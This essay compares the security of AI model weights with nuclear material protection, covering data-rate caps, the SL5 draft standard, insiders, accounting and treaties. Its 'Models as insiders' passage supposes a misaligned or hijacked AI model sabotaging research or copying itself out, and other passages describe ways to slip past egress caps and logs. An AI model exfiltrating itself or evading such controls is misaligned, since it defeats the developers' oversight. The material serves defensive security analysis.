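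The timing rule determines the size of the cap. If a security team takes three days to notice and cut off a strange flow of data, the cap for a 2-terabyte model must be below about 62 megabits per second. A careful company would set the cap well below that, since three days is a guess.

Limiting the outgoing flow of data is a central idea in the proposed standard for SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) calls for hardware to enforce the limit, so that an attacker who takes over the software still can't raise it. The standard leaves the number open because it depends on the size of the model and on the attacker.

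A cap is better than a vault wall in one respect, because the delay it causes has some value even if nobody detects the theft. Undetected thieves will get through any wall eventually, and the plutonium will be as useful as ever. A thief who hides inside normal traffic and uses only a tenth of a 10-megabit cap needs half a year to copy the model, and by then it may no longer be a frontier model.

The cap also restricts the company's own use of the model. At roughly four characters per token, 10 megabits per second carries about 300,000 tokens of plain text per second. That is enough for a research staff but not for a service with hundreds of millions of customers, many of whom also want images and video. Thiergart and colleagues designed the standard mainly for a company that is close to automating its own AI research and earns more from using its best model internally than from selling access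 to it. A vault is a reasonable comparison for such a model, but much less so for a public chatbot.

Several things weaken the parallel even for an internal model:

- A thief can compress the file. Engineers often store each weight in 4 bits instead of 16, usually with a modest loss of quality. That cuts 18.5 days to under five.
- Copies in different places each have their own way out. If ten sites hold the same model behind 10-megabit caps, a thief inside all ten can take a tenth of the file from each and finish in less than two days.
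- A removable drive avoids the cap altogether. Two terabytes now fit on a memory card the size of a fingernail, although filling one takes hours.
- No guard can arrest an attacker who is in another country. Cutting the connection ends the attempt, but the attacker keeps whatever has already left and can try again next week. Robbing a plutonium vault is far riskier for the people who do it.

Once defenders recognize a network theft, they can cut the connection in seconds, faster than any guard force could reach a physical intruder. Nearly all of the response time therefore goes into noticing the theft and deciding that it is real, which the break-in at Y-12 suggests people are bad at.

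### What surrounds the vault and the weights

The IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), the current version of INFCIRC/225, recommends keeping Category I material in the innermost of several nested areas. It recommends that this "inner area" have as few entrances as possible. The IAEA is revising its guidance, and NTI (2026), a nuclear security non-profit, wants the new version to keep up with security practice outside the nuclear industry.

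The SL5 standard, still a preliminary draft, applies the same layout to weights. The outer layer is an air-gapped network (one with no connection to the outside world), and all its machines are in shielded rooms called Red Zones. The network contains Weight Enclaves, which hold the weights and the few systems that need to read them. Each enclave occupies a single building. Transfers that exceed the data cap must travel on an encrypted drive.

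In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Sella Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 report, proposes that the US government lead a two-to-three-year programme to develop the tools for SL5, whether or not anyone uses them straight away. Nevo argues that companies won't do this by themselves because they would bear only a fraction of the harm from a theft, and because whichever company spent heavily on security first would fall behind its competitors.

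| Measure | INFCIRC/225 (Category I) | SL5 draft | Nevo's programme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layers | Hardened store in an inner area, inside a protected area | Weight Enclaves inside an air-gapped network, in Red Zones | Purpose-built data centres owned by the government |
| Entrances | As few as possible | Double interlocking doors (mantraps) at every way in | Entry only for vetted people whom the site needs |
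| Searches | People, vehicles and packages, going in and out | No wireless devices, cameras or microphones in Red Zones | – |
| Two-person rule | Constant surveillance of an occupied inner area, for example by working in pairs | Two cleared people present at all times, and two approvals for operations on weights | Systems that prevent one person from altering weights alone |
| Vetting | Trustworthiness checks before unescorted access | Five levels, with the highest required for unescorted access | Screening designed by government agencies |
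| Tests | Regular performance tests, including mock attacks | Attempts to get data out, and checks on sample chips | Quarterly attacks by government hackers |

The similarity arises because the SL5 draft borrows heavily from US government rules for rooms where people handle secret intelligence. Those rules also require someone to respond to an alarm within 5 minutes if the secrets are in the open and within 15 if they are locked away. Either response would come before a 27-minute transfer finished, provided the alarm went off when the copying started.

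The draft has no search rule of its own, probably because Thiergart and colleagues cover only measures that take years to prepare, and a company could start searching bags immediately. Searches would also find less at an AI company than at a nuclear site. A radiation detector at the gate can pick up plutonium in a lunch box, but a memory card holding model weights emits no radiation and looks like any other memory card. Preventing any machine with access to the weights from writing to a memory card is more promising.

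#### Cost and lead time

Nevo expects full-scale SL5 sites to cost tens of billions of dollars. The estimate isn't broken down, so it's hard to know how much is for security rather than the ordinary cost of a very large data centre. Small pilot sites would come first. They would run models but not train them, and could be used in an emergency to protect a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. Nevo thinks no existing facility can both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the strongest states.

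Thiergart and colleagues give no costs. They aim for companies to be ready by 2028 or 2029 to implement SL5 within six months of deciding to. Chips are among the slowest items because manufacturers have to design in the security features, which customers can't add later. The team is already building mock SL5 data centres with frontier developers, according to MATS, a research training programme.

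The draft thanks OpenAI's security chief and a deputy security chief of Anthropic, among others, for their contributions, although this doesn't mean they endorse it. Their companies may worry more about speed than about construction costs. Developers increasingly want to spread a training run over several sites. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might become impossible if the data had to travel between sites on drives. They don't yet know whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to use instead.

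#### Testing the protection

INFCIRC/225 recommends testing the whole system as well as its parts. In a force-on-force exercise, trained staff play the attackers described in the design basis threat, and the guards try to stop them. Nevo proposes that the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA run similar tests on important AI systems every quarter. They would use unknown software flaws, physical break-ins and deception, and would start some tests with an employee's login. The experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked specifications for top-level tests of this kind second in cost-effectiveness. The paper discloses that some of its authors work for Irregular, a company that sells such tests.

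Security tests can be compromised when test material reaches guards in advance. The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General reported that, during an inspection of Y-12 after the break-in, an inspector found a copy of the next day's knowledge test for guards in the patrol vehicle of the guard-force official escorting him. In 2004, the same office found that two guards had seen computer simulations of four attack scenarios before a test. People at a company whose product launch depends on the result would be at least as tempted to cheat.

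### Insiders

An insider is someone with authorised access who steals what the site protects, or helps others steal it. The timing rule fails against insiders. In the vault example, an employee with a badge and a key bypasses the fence, the open ground, the door and the vault wall. That removes 13 of the 18 minutes, leaving 5, but the guards need 10. Nobody has a reason to raise an alarm because the employee is allowed to be there. An engineer whose job includes moving weights between machines is in the same position, since the first half of a theft looks like normal work.

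A site has to detect forbidden actions by authorized people. The main method in both fields is the two-person rule. If one employee in a thousand would steal, about one random pair in a million would consist of two thieves. The real risk is higher, because colleagues become friends, share grievances and can recruit each other. US government guidance reproduced in the SL5 draft suggests rotating the pairs.

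The two-person rule also depends on each person understanding what the other is doing. Anyone can see a colleague put a canister in a bag, but a programmer can hide a few lines of data-copying code among thousands of others, and a tired reviewer may approve them all. Thiergart and colleagues also warn of attacks that combine many small, authorised operations to get the weights out. But a computer can enforce the rule more strictly than a guard can. For example, a company can split a cryptographic key between two people so that neither part works alone.

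The SL5 draft also keeps people away from the weights. Nobody may run commands interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and every program has to pass tests and receive a digital signature before it runs. This would be a serious burden for researchers who study a model's internals, because they tend to work by trial and error. People and models can experiment more freely on the network outside the enclaves, but without direct access to the weights.

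#### Checking people

Nuclear operators have their clearest advantage over AI companies in vetting. US law lets them send employees' fingerprints to the FBI for a criminal record check, and Nevo cites nuclear regulation as a precedent for the legal changes that AI companies might need. A private company without such powers can question employees extensively, but it can't check their answers against government intelligence files.

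The SL5 draft proposes vetting as close to a US security clearance as a company can manage. It sorts jobs into five sensitivity levels, from ordinary office access to custody of the weights. Everyone fills in a long disclosure form modelled on the clearance form, and for the top two levels the company also interviews applicants and their references. The company rescreens people every 18 months at the lowest level and every 13 months at the highest. People in sensitive jobs have to report foreign contacts and planned travel, and custodians accept restrictions on where they work afterwards.

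Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough against a state that can spend years and up to a billion dollars on a single operation, and say companies may need the government's help. The strongest part of the nuclear approach to insiders may therefore be unavailable to a company acting alone. Employment and privacy laws in California, where several leading developers are based, may limit monitoring. The draft also leaves open how to screen foreign citizens to an equal standard, which matters a great deal in a field that recruits worldwide.

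Vetting also goes out of date. Someone who passes every check may run into debt or fall out with a manager two years later. The guidance in the draft notes that disgruntled behaviour and conflicts with colleagues come before some insider crimes, and suggests that security teams use personnel records. This intrudes on employees' privacy. The company may also end up watching the people who complain about its security, who may be the people it most needs to hear from.

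#### Models as insiders

Thiergart and colleagues count AI models as possible insiders, because a misaligned or hijacked model might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company. They expect much of the protection against states to help here too, but their first draft contains no measures specifically for this threat. A data cap works equally well whether a person or a model is doing the copying, but background checks are useless against models. Under the two-person rule, copies of the same model should count as one employee, so having one copy review code that another wrote would not satisfy the rule.

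#### Offices outside the protected network

Most of the measures above protect the rooms and machines that hold the weights, but a thief can learn useful things elsewhere in the company. An employee could hide a recording device in an executive meeting room. The SL5 draft bans microphones from Red Zones and calls for soundproof walls around them, but a meeting room with no connection to the protected network could be outside those zones. A recording made there might help someone plan a theft, for example by revealing who has access to the weights or which security project is running late.

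An outsider who breaks into ordinary business systems, such as payroll and internal chat, can also use them to find insiders to recruit. Salary records show who might be open to a bribe, and internal messages can show who is unhappy. Keeping the weights on a separate network doesn't remove this risk, but the intruder would still have to do most of the work of stealing them.

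## Keeping count and recovering what is stolen

A thief, particularly one who works at the site, can get past every barrier and alarm. Nuclear operators therefore keep accounts of their material, measuring stocks and flows so that a loss shows up as a discrepancy. The accounts can reveal a theft that nobody saw, and investigators use them to work out how much material to look for.

### When 0.8 kilograms is missing

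Suppose a plant that makes plutonium fuel starts a six-month period with 100.0 kilograms of plutonium. It receives 20.0 kilograms and ships 18.0, so its books show 102.0. Staff then stop the machines, clean them out and measure everything on site, and they find 101.2. The IAEA calls the gap "material unaccounted for":

Opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock = material unaccounted for

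100.0 + 20.0 − 18.0 − 101.2 = 0.8 kg

At a site that only stores sealed items, such as finished fuel assemblies, the answer should be exactly zero, and anything else means a lost item or a mistake in the records. A plant that handles powders and liquids rarely gets zero, because its scales and chemical analyses are slightly off and some material stays stuck in pipes and filters. The answer can even be negative, as if the plant had gained plutonium.

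Whether an apparent loss of 0.8 kilograms is alarming depends on how accurate the measurements are. Engineers estimate the error in each measurement and combine these estimates into a standard error for the whole material balance. They can then work out how often measurement error alone would produce an apparent loss this large.

| Standard error of the balance | 0.8 kg in standard errors | How often error alone would produce such a loss |
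| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 kg | 8 | Practically never |
| 0.24 kg | 3.3 | About 1 count in 2,300 |
| 0.4 kg | 2 | About 1 count in 44 |

*Quality assurance and accounting requirements*, in the online edition of US federal regulations (eCFR), requires plants with large amounts of weapons-usable material to investigate any difference that exceeds three standard errors and is also more than 200 grams of plutonium or 300 grams of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. A plant would have to investigate the missing 0.8 kilograms if its standard error were 0.1 or 0.24 kilograms, but not if it were 0.4.

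The less accurate plant would break the rules anyway, because its standard error must also stay below 0.1 percent of its "active inventory". The eCFR defines this as the sum of all four terms in the equation, leaving out any value that appears twice and comes from the same measurement, such as the contents of a container that stayed sealed throughout. If there are no such containers, the active inventory in the example is 239.2 kilograms and the limit is about 0.24 kilograms.

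Because the limit is a percentage, accounting works less well in big plants. A plant with an active inventory of 10 tonnes could have a standard error of almost 10 kilograms and would not have to investigate a loss of 29 kilograms.

The IAEA sets the "significant quantity" at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. With roughly this much material, someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses during manufacture. IAEA inspectors use the significant quantity to plan safeguards checks on states. The Category I thresholds are much lower, at 2 kilograms of plutonium and 5 kilograms of uranium-235.

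Accounting is also slow. US plants must take a full inventory at least every six months and then have 45 days to work out the result. The IAEA estimates that a well-prepared state could turn plutonium metal into bomb components in 7 to 10 days, and pure plutonium oxide in one to three weeks. A thief who stole material just after an inventory would have months before the next one. Operators therefore rely on seals, cameras and spot checks between inventories.

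### Stealing a little at a time

An insider can try to keep each theft below the alarm threshold. In the example plant, with a standard error of 0.24 kilograms, the threshold is 0.72 kilograms. An employee who takes half a kilogram in six months has about an 18 percent chance of setting off the alarm.

Repeating the theft is riskier for the employee. If he or she takes half a kilogram in each of four periods, the total loss is 2 kilograms. Measurement errors partly cancel out over time, so if they are independent, the standard error of the running total grows only to 0.48 kilograms. The loss is then more than four standard errors and will probably set off an alarm, although by that time two years have passed and the employee has a Category I quantity. This calculation would not hold if a scale always read slightly high or low, because its errors would add up instead of cancelling.

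The best-known real case is the theft by Leonid Smirnov, an engineer at the Luch plant in Podolsk, near Moscow. Between May and September 1992, he stole uranium enriched to about 90 percent, filling small vials while his colleagues were out smoking. In Frontline's *Yuri Smirnov*, a 1996 interview whose title gets his first name wrong, he says he did the weighing and the accounts himself. The plant allowed for "irretrievable losses" of around 3 percent. Smirnov worked neatly enough to lose less than that, so he could take the difference home. Nobody searched his bag, and the exit had no radiation detectors.

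Smirnov collected 1,538 grams and kept it in a jar on his balcony. Noelle Camp, an analyst at Sandia National Laboratories, writes in *Lessons from a Real-Life Insider* that he stole 25 to 30 times, that the thefts totaled 1 percent of the material at the Luch plant, and that nobody there noticed. If that percentage is right, the plant held about 150 kilograms. An inventory that met today's US limit would probably have revealed the thefts, provided the plant had measured its waste instead of assuming a loss.

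Smirnov could have defeated better scales by writing down false figures. The US rules require plants to separate accounting from production and to divide the work so that people check one another. The IAEA's *Use of Nuclear Material Accounting and Control for Nuclear Security Purposes*, a guide concerned mainly with insiders, recommends that two people verify every handling of an item and the record of it. It also recommends checking containers labelled empty and controlling other materials that a thief could substitute for the stolen one. The guide warns that an insider might deliberately make the measurements less precise. In the example plant, raising the standard error from 0.24 to 0.4 kilograms would hide the missing 0.8 kilograms.

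### Searching for lost material

If an alarm goes off or someone makes a credible claim to have stolen material, staff first have to find out whether anything is missing. The IAEA guide recommends an emergency inventory, which may cover only one room if, for example, somebody has broken the lock on its door. Staff check the most attractive material first. The NRC expects a plant's accounts to show quickly whether a significant quantity is really missing, and to provide information that helps investigators recover it.

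Once material has left the site, recovering it is a job for the police, and much of their success has depended on luck or stings. Police in Podolsk arrested Smirnov at the railway station because he was talking to neighbours whom they suspected of stealing batteries. Atomic Archive's *Information on Nuclear Smuggling Incidents* describes two German cases from 1994. In Landshut, an undercover operation recovered less than a gram of highly enriched uranium and 120 pellets of low-enriched uranium. In Munich, officers posing as buyers intercepted smuggled plutonium.

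The broadest record is the IAEA's Incident and Trafficking Database, to which 145 states report voluntarily. It contains 4,626 incidents from 1993 to 2025, most of which have little to do with nuclear bombs. According to Physics Today's *IAEA tracks unauthorized incidents involving radioactive material* (2026), only about 14 percent involved nuclear material, and 359 were likely connected with trafficking or malicious use.

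The database includes 730 thefts or attempted thefts, almost 55 percent of them during transport. In more than 59 percent of the transport cases, or roughly 240, nobody has recovered the material. Nuclear News' *More than half of material thefts reported to IAEA occurred during transport* (2026) puts the unrecovered cases at about 400, but that is the total number of transport cases.

This sounds worse than it is, because thieves mostly take industrial and medical devices for their resale or scrap value. Authorities try harder to find dangerous material. IAEA (2019) noted a high recovery rate for the three most dangerous of its five categories of radioactive source, but no follow-up report of recovery for most incidents with weaker sources. A Japanese summary by the JAEA, Japan's atomic energy agency, shows the same pattern in 2024. It lists 20 thefts. Eighteen involved weak sources, ten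 of which were still missing, and the authorities had recovered the more dangerous sources in the other two.

Between 1993 and 2018, states reported few trafficking incidents with weapons-usable material. There were 12 with highly enriched uranium and 2 with plutonium, not counting plutonium in instruments and smoke detectors. The last seizure of kilogram quantities was in 1994. But the IAEA noted signs that some of the seized material was a sample from a larger stock, and nobody knows how many sales succeeded. The reports cover only incidents that states discovered, so they cannot show what share of thefts goes undetected.

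Still, recovering stolen plutonium removes a specific danger, because the thief no longer has it. If the accounts are good, investigators can compare the weight recovered with the weight missing and know whether to keep looking. Luch's accounts were too poor for this. Smirnov told Frontline that the plant couldn't add his uranium back to its totals, because its records showed none missing.

### The same sum for a copied file

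Now suppose an AI company has three authorised copies of a model's weights. During the month it makes one copy for a new data centre and deletes one at an old data centre, and at the end of the month it finds three:

3 + 1 − 1 − 3 = 0

If a thief copied the file in the meantime, the company will still find nothing missing. Better measurement would not help, because the company can already check its copies down to the last bit, and all of them are in place. The missing 0.8 kilograms of plutonium gave the fuel plant a chance to discover a theft months after its alarms had failed, but the AI company has no such shortfall to find and may never learn of the theft.

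Copying is closer to what the IAEA calls undeclared production. In one of its examples, an operator secretly puts extra uranium into a reactor under safeguards, lets some of it turn into plutonium, and takes the material out. The declared stock balances throughout, so inspectors have to look at activities as well as stocks, for example by checking a plant's design and camera footage and taking environmental samples. A company worried about copying would similarly have to watch every machine that can read the weights.

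Recovery is also much less useful for weights than for plutonium, where getting all the stolen material back ends the emergency. If police arrest a thief and seize a drive with the weights on it, they can't tell from the drive whether it was the only copy. The thief may have already sent another abroad. The arrest may still reveal how the thief got in and which model is at risk, but the company should assume that other copies exist.

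### What the absence of known thefts shows

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though it notes other breaches at leading AI companies, including an intrusion into Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed weight theft appears to have become public between then and early December 2026.

This is weak evidence that no theft has happened. A theft becomes publicly confirmed only if the company notices it, somebody discloses it, and there is enough evidence to prove it. A company that notices a theft has commercial reasons to keep quiet, and a government investigating it may also want secrecy. A state that has stolen a model has good reason to use it discreetly.

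A hypothetical example shows why the lack of publicly confirmed thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a thief has copied a frontier model at 30 percent. If a theft would have had a 90 percent chance of being publicly confirmed, hearing of none should lower the estimate to about 4 percent. If that chance was only 20 percent, the estimate should fall only to about 26 percent.

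The absence of known thefts is stronger evidence about thieves who want attention or quick money, because someone who posts a frontier model online or sells it widely will probably expose the theft. The leak of a Meta model in 2023, for example, became obvious once people were downloading it. The absence of known thefts is weakest as evidence about intelligence services, which are also the attackers that companies are worst at stopping.

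Nuclear incidents can take years to be recorded, even though the field has inventories, radiation detectors and, since 1995, an international database. IAEA (2025) counted 147 reports for 2024, only three of them likely related to trafficking or malicious use. The total rose to 236 the next year, an increase the IAEA attributed to retrospective reporting, according to Nuclear News.

### Technical ways to control copies

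Since counting can't detect a copy, companies need other ways to notice copying, or to make a stolen copy useless.

The simplest measure is a register of every authorised copy, with its location and the people responsible for it. This needs only ordinary software and some discipline. The register shows a company where to put its guards and alarms, and it exposes careless copies made by honest staff, such as the ones Thiergart described on researchers' laptops. It does not detect theft, because a thief won't register a copy.

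Keeping fewer copies at fewer sites is equally feasible today, and RAND recommended it in 2024. If each site had an independent 2 percent chance of theft per year, a company with ten sites would have an 18 percent chance of at least one theft in a year, compared with 4 percent for a company with two. But using fewer sites means slower service, less spare capacity and greater exposure to a power cut or fire, so a company with customers around the world will resist going down to two.

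#### Logging what leaves

Companies can also log outgoing data with decades-old tools. This is the closest substitute for material accounting, because stolen weights have to leave over the network or on a physical device. A company can add up all the data that left, subtract the traffic it can explain, and investigate the rest.

The method has the same weakness as accounting in a large plutonium plant. Suppose a public AI service sends out 1,000 terabytes a day and matches 99.9 percent of this to customers' requests. That leaves 1 terabyte a day unexplained. A thief who removes a 2-terabyte model over a month adds about 67 gigabytes a day, or 7 percent of the unexplained traffic, which would be easy to miss. A research site that caps its outgoing data at 10 megabits per second sends at most 108 gigabytes a day. At the same matching rate, only about 0.1 gigabytes would be unexplained, so an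 extra 67 gigabytes would stand out immediately.

A thief might evade the matching, for example by hiding pieces of the weights in answers to an accomplice's customer account. Logs also help only if attackers can't edit them, so a company should store them on systems that the people handling the weights don't control. This avoids giving one person both jobs, as with Smirnov, who weighed the uranium and kept the accounts.

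#### Tying weights to hardware

Encryption is a better answer to the copying objection. A company can store the weights only in encrypted form and release the key only to particular chips, after verifying which software each is running. A thief can then copy the encrypted file but can't use it.

Limits on data rates slow the theft of a huge file but don't protect a key, because the key is so small. A typical key is 256 bits long and would pass through a 10-megabit-per-second cap in about 26 millionths of a second. The key must therefore never leave protected hardware in readable form. Since the chips have to decrypt the weights to calculate with them, the attacker's next target is the memory of a running machine.

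Confidential computing is meant to protect that memory by isolating part of the processor from the machine's own operators. Nvidia has sold AI chips with such features since its H100 generation. Researchers have broken comparable protection on ordinary processors by tapping the memory lines, which requires physical access but not a state's budget. Experts surveyed for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing for weights and other key components fourth in importance. The survey lists it as work the field still has to do, which suggests that it does not yet protect every running copy.

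The same experts ranked a "tamper-proof secure weight module" eighth. This specialised device would hold the weights, perform the calculations and send out only the model's answers. *AI Security Priorities* describes it as something to "design and build", so companies cannot order one yet. If it worked, it would make some of the methods of nuclear accounting usable for weights. A company could count its modules and check their seals, much as a fuel store counts its assemblies, and would know from a missing module that a model was missing.

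But the weights exist elsewhere before anyone loads them into the modules. They are created on large training clusters that many engineers use constantly, and companies keep backups in case of failure. A thief would target those copies instead. A sealed module would also be awkward for researchers who need to change a model or study its internals. Dedicated hardware therefore looks most promising for finished models that a company wants to run at many sites.

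None of these measures can recover a usable copy once it has been stolen, and distillation can transfer some of a model's abilities without a copy of the weights.

### Treating weights as secrets

Like a bomb design, model weights are information that a thief can copy freely, so the rules for nuclear secrets may be a better precedent than the rules for nuclear material.

The US Atomic Energy Act has unusually strict rules for such information. "Restricted data" covers the design, manufacture and use of nuclear weapons, the production of the materials for them, and the use of those materials to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call this data "born secret" because, unlike most government secrets, it doesn't need an official to classify it. It is secret from the moment someone creates it, even if that person is a private citizen who has never seen a classified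 document.

Kylie Zhang and Peter Henderson, writing for Princeton CITP, explain that anyone who communicates or receives restricted data with intent to injure the United States, or with reason to believe it will be used to do so, can face a fine and prison. The attorney general can also ask a court to stop a disclosure before it happens.

In 1979, the government went to court to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from publishing an article by Howard Morland about how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had relied on public sources and interviews. The government argued that the danger lay in combining ideas that nobody had published together, and a judge, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. Several months later, a newspaper printed a letter with similar information. The government dropped the case and the magazine ran the article, so no higher court ruled on whether the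 born-secret doctrine is constitutional.

Zhang and Henderson think the Act might already apply to some weights. If a developer publishes a model from which people can extract restricted nuclear information, the weights themselves might be born secret. For a closed model with effective filters, perhaps only certain outputs would be. This reading is plausible but untested. It would also protect weights only for their nuclear content, so a model that was very good at hacking but contained no restricted nuclear information would fall outside the Act.

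Congress could write a similar law for frontier weights in general. Its main advantage would be that the duty to protect the weights would begin as soon as they existed, before anyone had tested what the model could do. It would also bind private companies directly, and apply to people who received a stolen copy as well as those who took it. But legislators would need a workable definition of the weights it covered, which would be harder to write than one for the "design of an atomic weapon." Companies would probably also need security clearances for many of their engineers, including foreign citizens who might not get them.

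#### What the wartime spies took

The Manhattan Project's record on secrecy is discouraging. Los Alamos was remote and fenced, censors read residents' mail, and the project tried to tell people only what their work required. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who had come with the British team, still gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in June 1945. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, had independently passed on information about the same design. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was largely a copy of the American one.

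No inventory could have caught Fuchs or Hall, because nothing was missing. American codebreakers found evidence of the spying years later in intercepted Soviet messages, and Fuchs confessed in January 1950. His arrest neither recovered the secrets nor exposed Hall. The FBI questioned Hall in 1951, but the government never charged him, and the public learned of his spying only in the 1990s. Similarly, a company that catches one thief of its model weights probably could not recover them and might not discover other thieves.

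Weights should be easier to protect than the secrets Fuchs took, since nobody can memorise a model's weights. They also lose much of their value as better models appear, so delaying theft by a year or two would help more with a model than with a bomb design.

But the Soviet Union could not use the stolen design straight away. It still had to find uranium, build reactors and separate plutonium, which took until 1949 even with a vast state programme. By contrast, someone who steals readable weights may be able to rent enough computing power to run them the same day.

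## What states promise by treaty and how others check

A thief who carries plutonium over a border, or runs a stolen model on rented computers abroad, has escaped the victim's police. Other countries also have an interest in how well the victim guards its material, because a bomb could explode in any of their cities. States have tried to address both problems for civilian nuclear material in the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, which opened for signature in 1980, and in its 2005 Amendment.

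### The duty to protect

The 1980 text of the Convention, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), sets levels of protection only for civilian material in international transport. These levels apply from when the material leaves the shipper's site until it reaches the receiver's. Category I material needs constant escorts in close contact with a response force, and the sender, receiver and carrier must agree in advance when and where responsibility changes hands. A state may not allow an export until it has assurances that the shipment will get the required protection. It needs the same assurances before importing from a state outside the Convention, so non-members must also meet the standard to trade with members.

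The 1980 text's articles on crime and on recovering stolen material already applied to material inside a country, though summaries often suggest otherwise. An employee who stole uranium from a civilian plant by carrying it out in his bag committed a crime under the Convention, but the Convention did not require the state to have bags searched.

Some states began calling the Convention "incomplete" in 1999, according to the IAEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (2005). The parties adopted the Amendment in July 2005. The *2005 Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* (Centre for International Law, 2005) obliges each state to protect civilian material in use, storage and transport against theft, and nuclear facilities against sabotage. To do this, the state must pass laws, designate a competent authority to carry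 them out, and apply twelve Fundamental Principles "insofar as is reasonable and practicable".

The Amendment took almost eleven more years to enter into force, because two thirds of the parties to the original Convention had to ratify it. New states kept joining the Convention, and every three that joined raised the threshold by two. National leaders pushed for ratification at several summits. By April 2016 the Convention had 152 parties, and Nicaragua met the threshold by becoming the 102nd to ratify the Amendment, which took effect on 8 May.

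In July 2025 the Convention had 165 parties and the Amendment had 138, according to the IAEA's *Marking a Milestone*. The other 27 are still bound only by the 1980 text. The list of parties in OECD NEA's *Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material* includes 30 countries with an operating nuclear power plant and every nuclear-armed state except North Korea. Iran, which also has an operating plant, is not on the list.

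### Crimes, extradition and recovery

Each party must make certain acts crimes under its own law. The 1980 list includes theft, embezzlement and fraud involving nuclear material, demanding it by force or threats, and threatening to kill people with it. The Amendment adds smuggling across borders, sabotage of facilities, and organising or knowingly helping a group that does any of these things.

Suppose a technician steals highly enriched uranium from a civilian laboratory, and police in another country find her. That country must either extradite her or pass the case to its own prosecutors, "without exception whatsoever". It needs a law that lets it try her even if she is a foreigner and the theft happened elsewhere. If it has no extradition treaty with the country where she stole the uranium, it can use the Convention as the legal basis for extraditing her. Under the Amendment, it cannot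 refuse extradition merely because her motives were political. It can refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe that the other country wants to persecute her for her religion, nationality or opinions.

The arrangement leaves thieves few places to hide, but it does not guarantee a serious trial. A government that sympathised with the technician could pass the case to prosecutors who quietly dropped it.

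States must also help recover stolen material. A party must tell other states that appear to be affected about a theft "as soon as possible". If the victim asks for help, the other parties must provide it to the greatest feasible extent and return any material they find. No state has to share information that would endanger its own security.

### One fence, several sets of rules

UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in April 2004, binds every member of the United Nations, including those that have joined neither the Convention nor the Amendment. It requires them to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state groups. This includes giving related materials "appropriate effective" physical protection, a standard the resolution does not define. A committee collects reports from governments but does not inspect sites.

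INFCIRC/225, the IAEA's recommendations, is much more detailed but is not binding by itself. The Amendment's preamble recognises that international recommendations can provide guidance, but it doesn't name INFCIRC/225 or require states to follow it.

A fence around Category II uranium shows how international rules and national law work together. Resolution 1540 requires the state to protect the uranium effectively. The Amendment also requires the state to match the protection to the danger and use several layers. INFCIRC/225 recommends a protected perimeter with intrusion detection. The operator's licence may then specify the height of the fence and how often someone tests the sensors. An operator that neglects the sensors breaks national law. It is harder to say whether the state has broken the Amendment, because the state must meet these requirements only as far as is "reasonable and practicable".

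Recommendations can also become binding through trade. US export rules require the receiving country's protection to be at least comparable to what INFCIRC/225 recommends, so a foreign reactor that uses American fuel may have to follow that guidance.

This division of labour lets states keep a short treaty that few of them object to, while experts update the details without waiting for 102 parliaments to approve the changes. These updates are also slow. The current revision of INFCIRC/225 dates from 2011, and the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Report 2025* (2025) lists two expert meetings on the next revision, in April and May 2025.

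### What other states can see

Under the Amendment, responsibility for protecting nuclear material within a country "rests entirely with that State". The state also judges whether the protection is good enough, and can exempt material it reasonably decides does not need protection. Its main reporting duty is to send the IAEA the laws and regulations that put the Convention into effect. If two parties disagree about what the Convention requires, either can take the other to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, unless one of them opted out when it joined.

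The nearest thing to an inspection is a visit by the International Physical Protection Advisory Service (IPPAS). IAEA staff and experts from other countries study a state's rules, usually visit a site, and recommend improvements. They come only when the state invites them, and confidentiality rules limit what the IAEA can publish. The IAEA completed five of these missions between July 2024 and June 2025. At that rate, visiting each of the 30 parties with power reactors once would take six years, even if the IAEA sent no missions anywhere else. In March the EU (2026) also noted a "significant funding shortfall" in parts of the IAEA's nuclear security work.

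These missions are useful to a government that wants to improve. They reassure other countries less, because a government with something to hide can choose not to invite one. States with sensitive programmes do sometimes invite missions. Pakistan, which has nuclear weapons, announced plans to receive one in 2026, according to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace's *The Hiroshima Report 2026* (2026).

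Supplier countries can insist on more. American teams visit foreign sites that hold US-supplied nuclear material. According to a 2011 review by the US Government Accountability Office, the teams found that protection met the IAEA's guidelines on only about half of their 55 visits between 1994 and 2010. The figures are old, and some sites improved after the visits. But the countries concerned had promised adequate protection, which suggests that written assurances are considerably less reliable than visits.

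The biggest gap is that the amended Convention excludes material that a state keeps for military purposes, along with any facility that contains it. The Convention therefore does not cover the uranium store at Y-12, which three protesters reached in 2012, or most of the world's weapons-usable material. According to the Hiroshima Organization for Global Peace, military stocks of separated plutonium have grown in India, Israel, Pakistan and the United States. The Convention's preamble expresses an understanding that states will protect military stocks stringently, but no article obliges them to. Resolution 1540 makes no exception for these stocks, but it is the vaguest of the rules.

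### The review conference in April 2027

The Amendment required one conference, five years after it entered into force, to review how states were implementing it and whether it was still adequate. Later conferences take place only if a majority of the parties asks for one, and they must be at least five years apart.

The first review conference met in Vienna in March 2022, when the Amendment had 129 parties, according to the IAEA's *Parties to the Amendment to the Convention on Physical Protection*. Case Lackner (2024) writes in *Next Steps for the Amendment to the Convention on the Physical Protection* that people broadly considered it a success, largely because the parties agreed on an outcome document by consensus. Reaching consensus a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine was an achievement, but a modest one, since a document that every party accepts is unlikely to name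 those with poor security.

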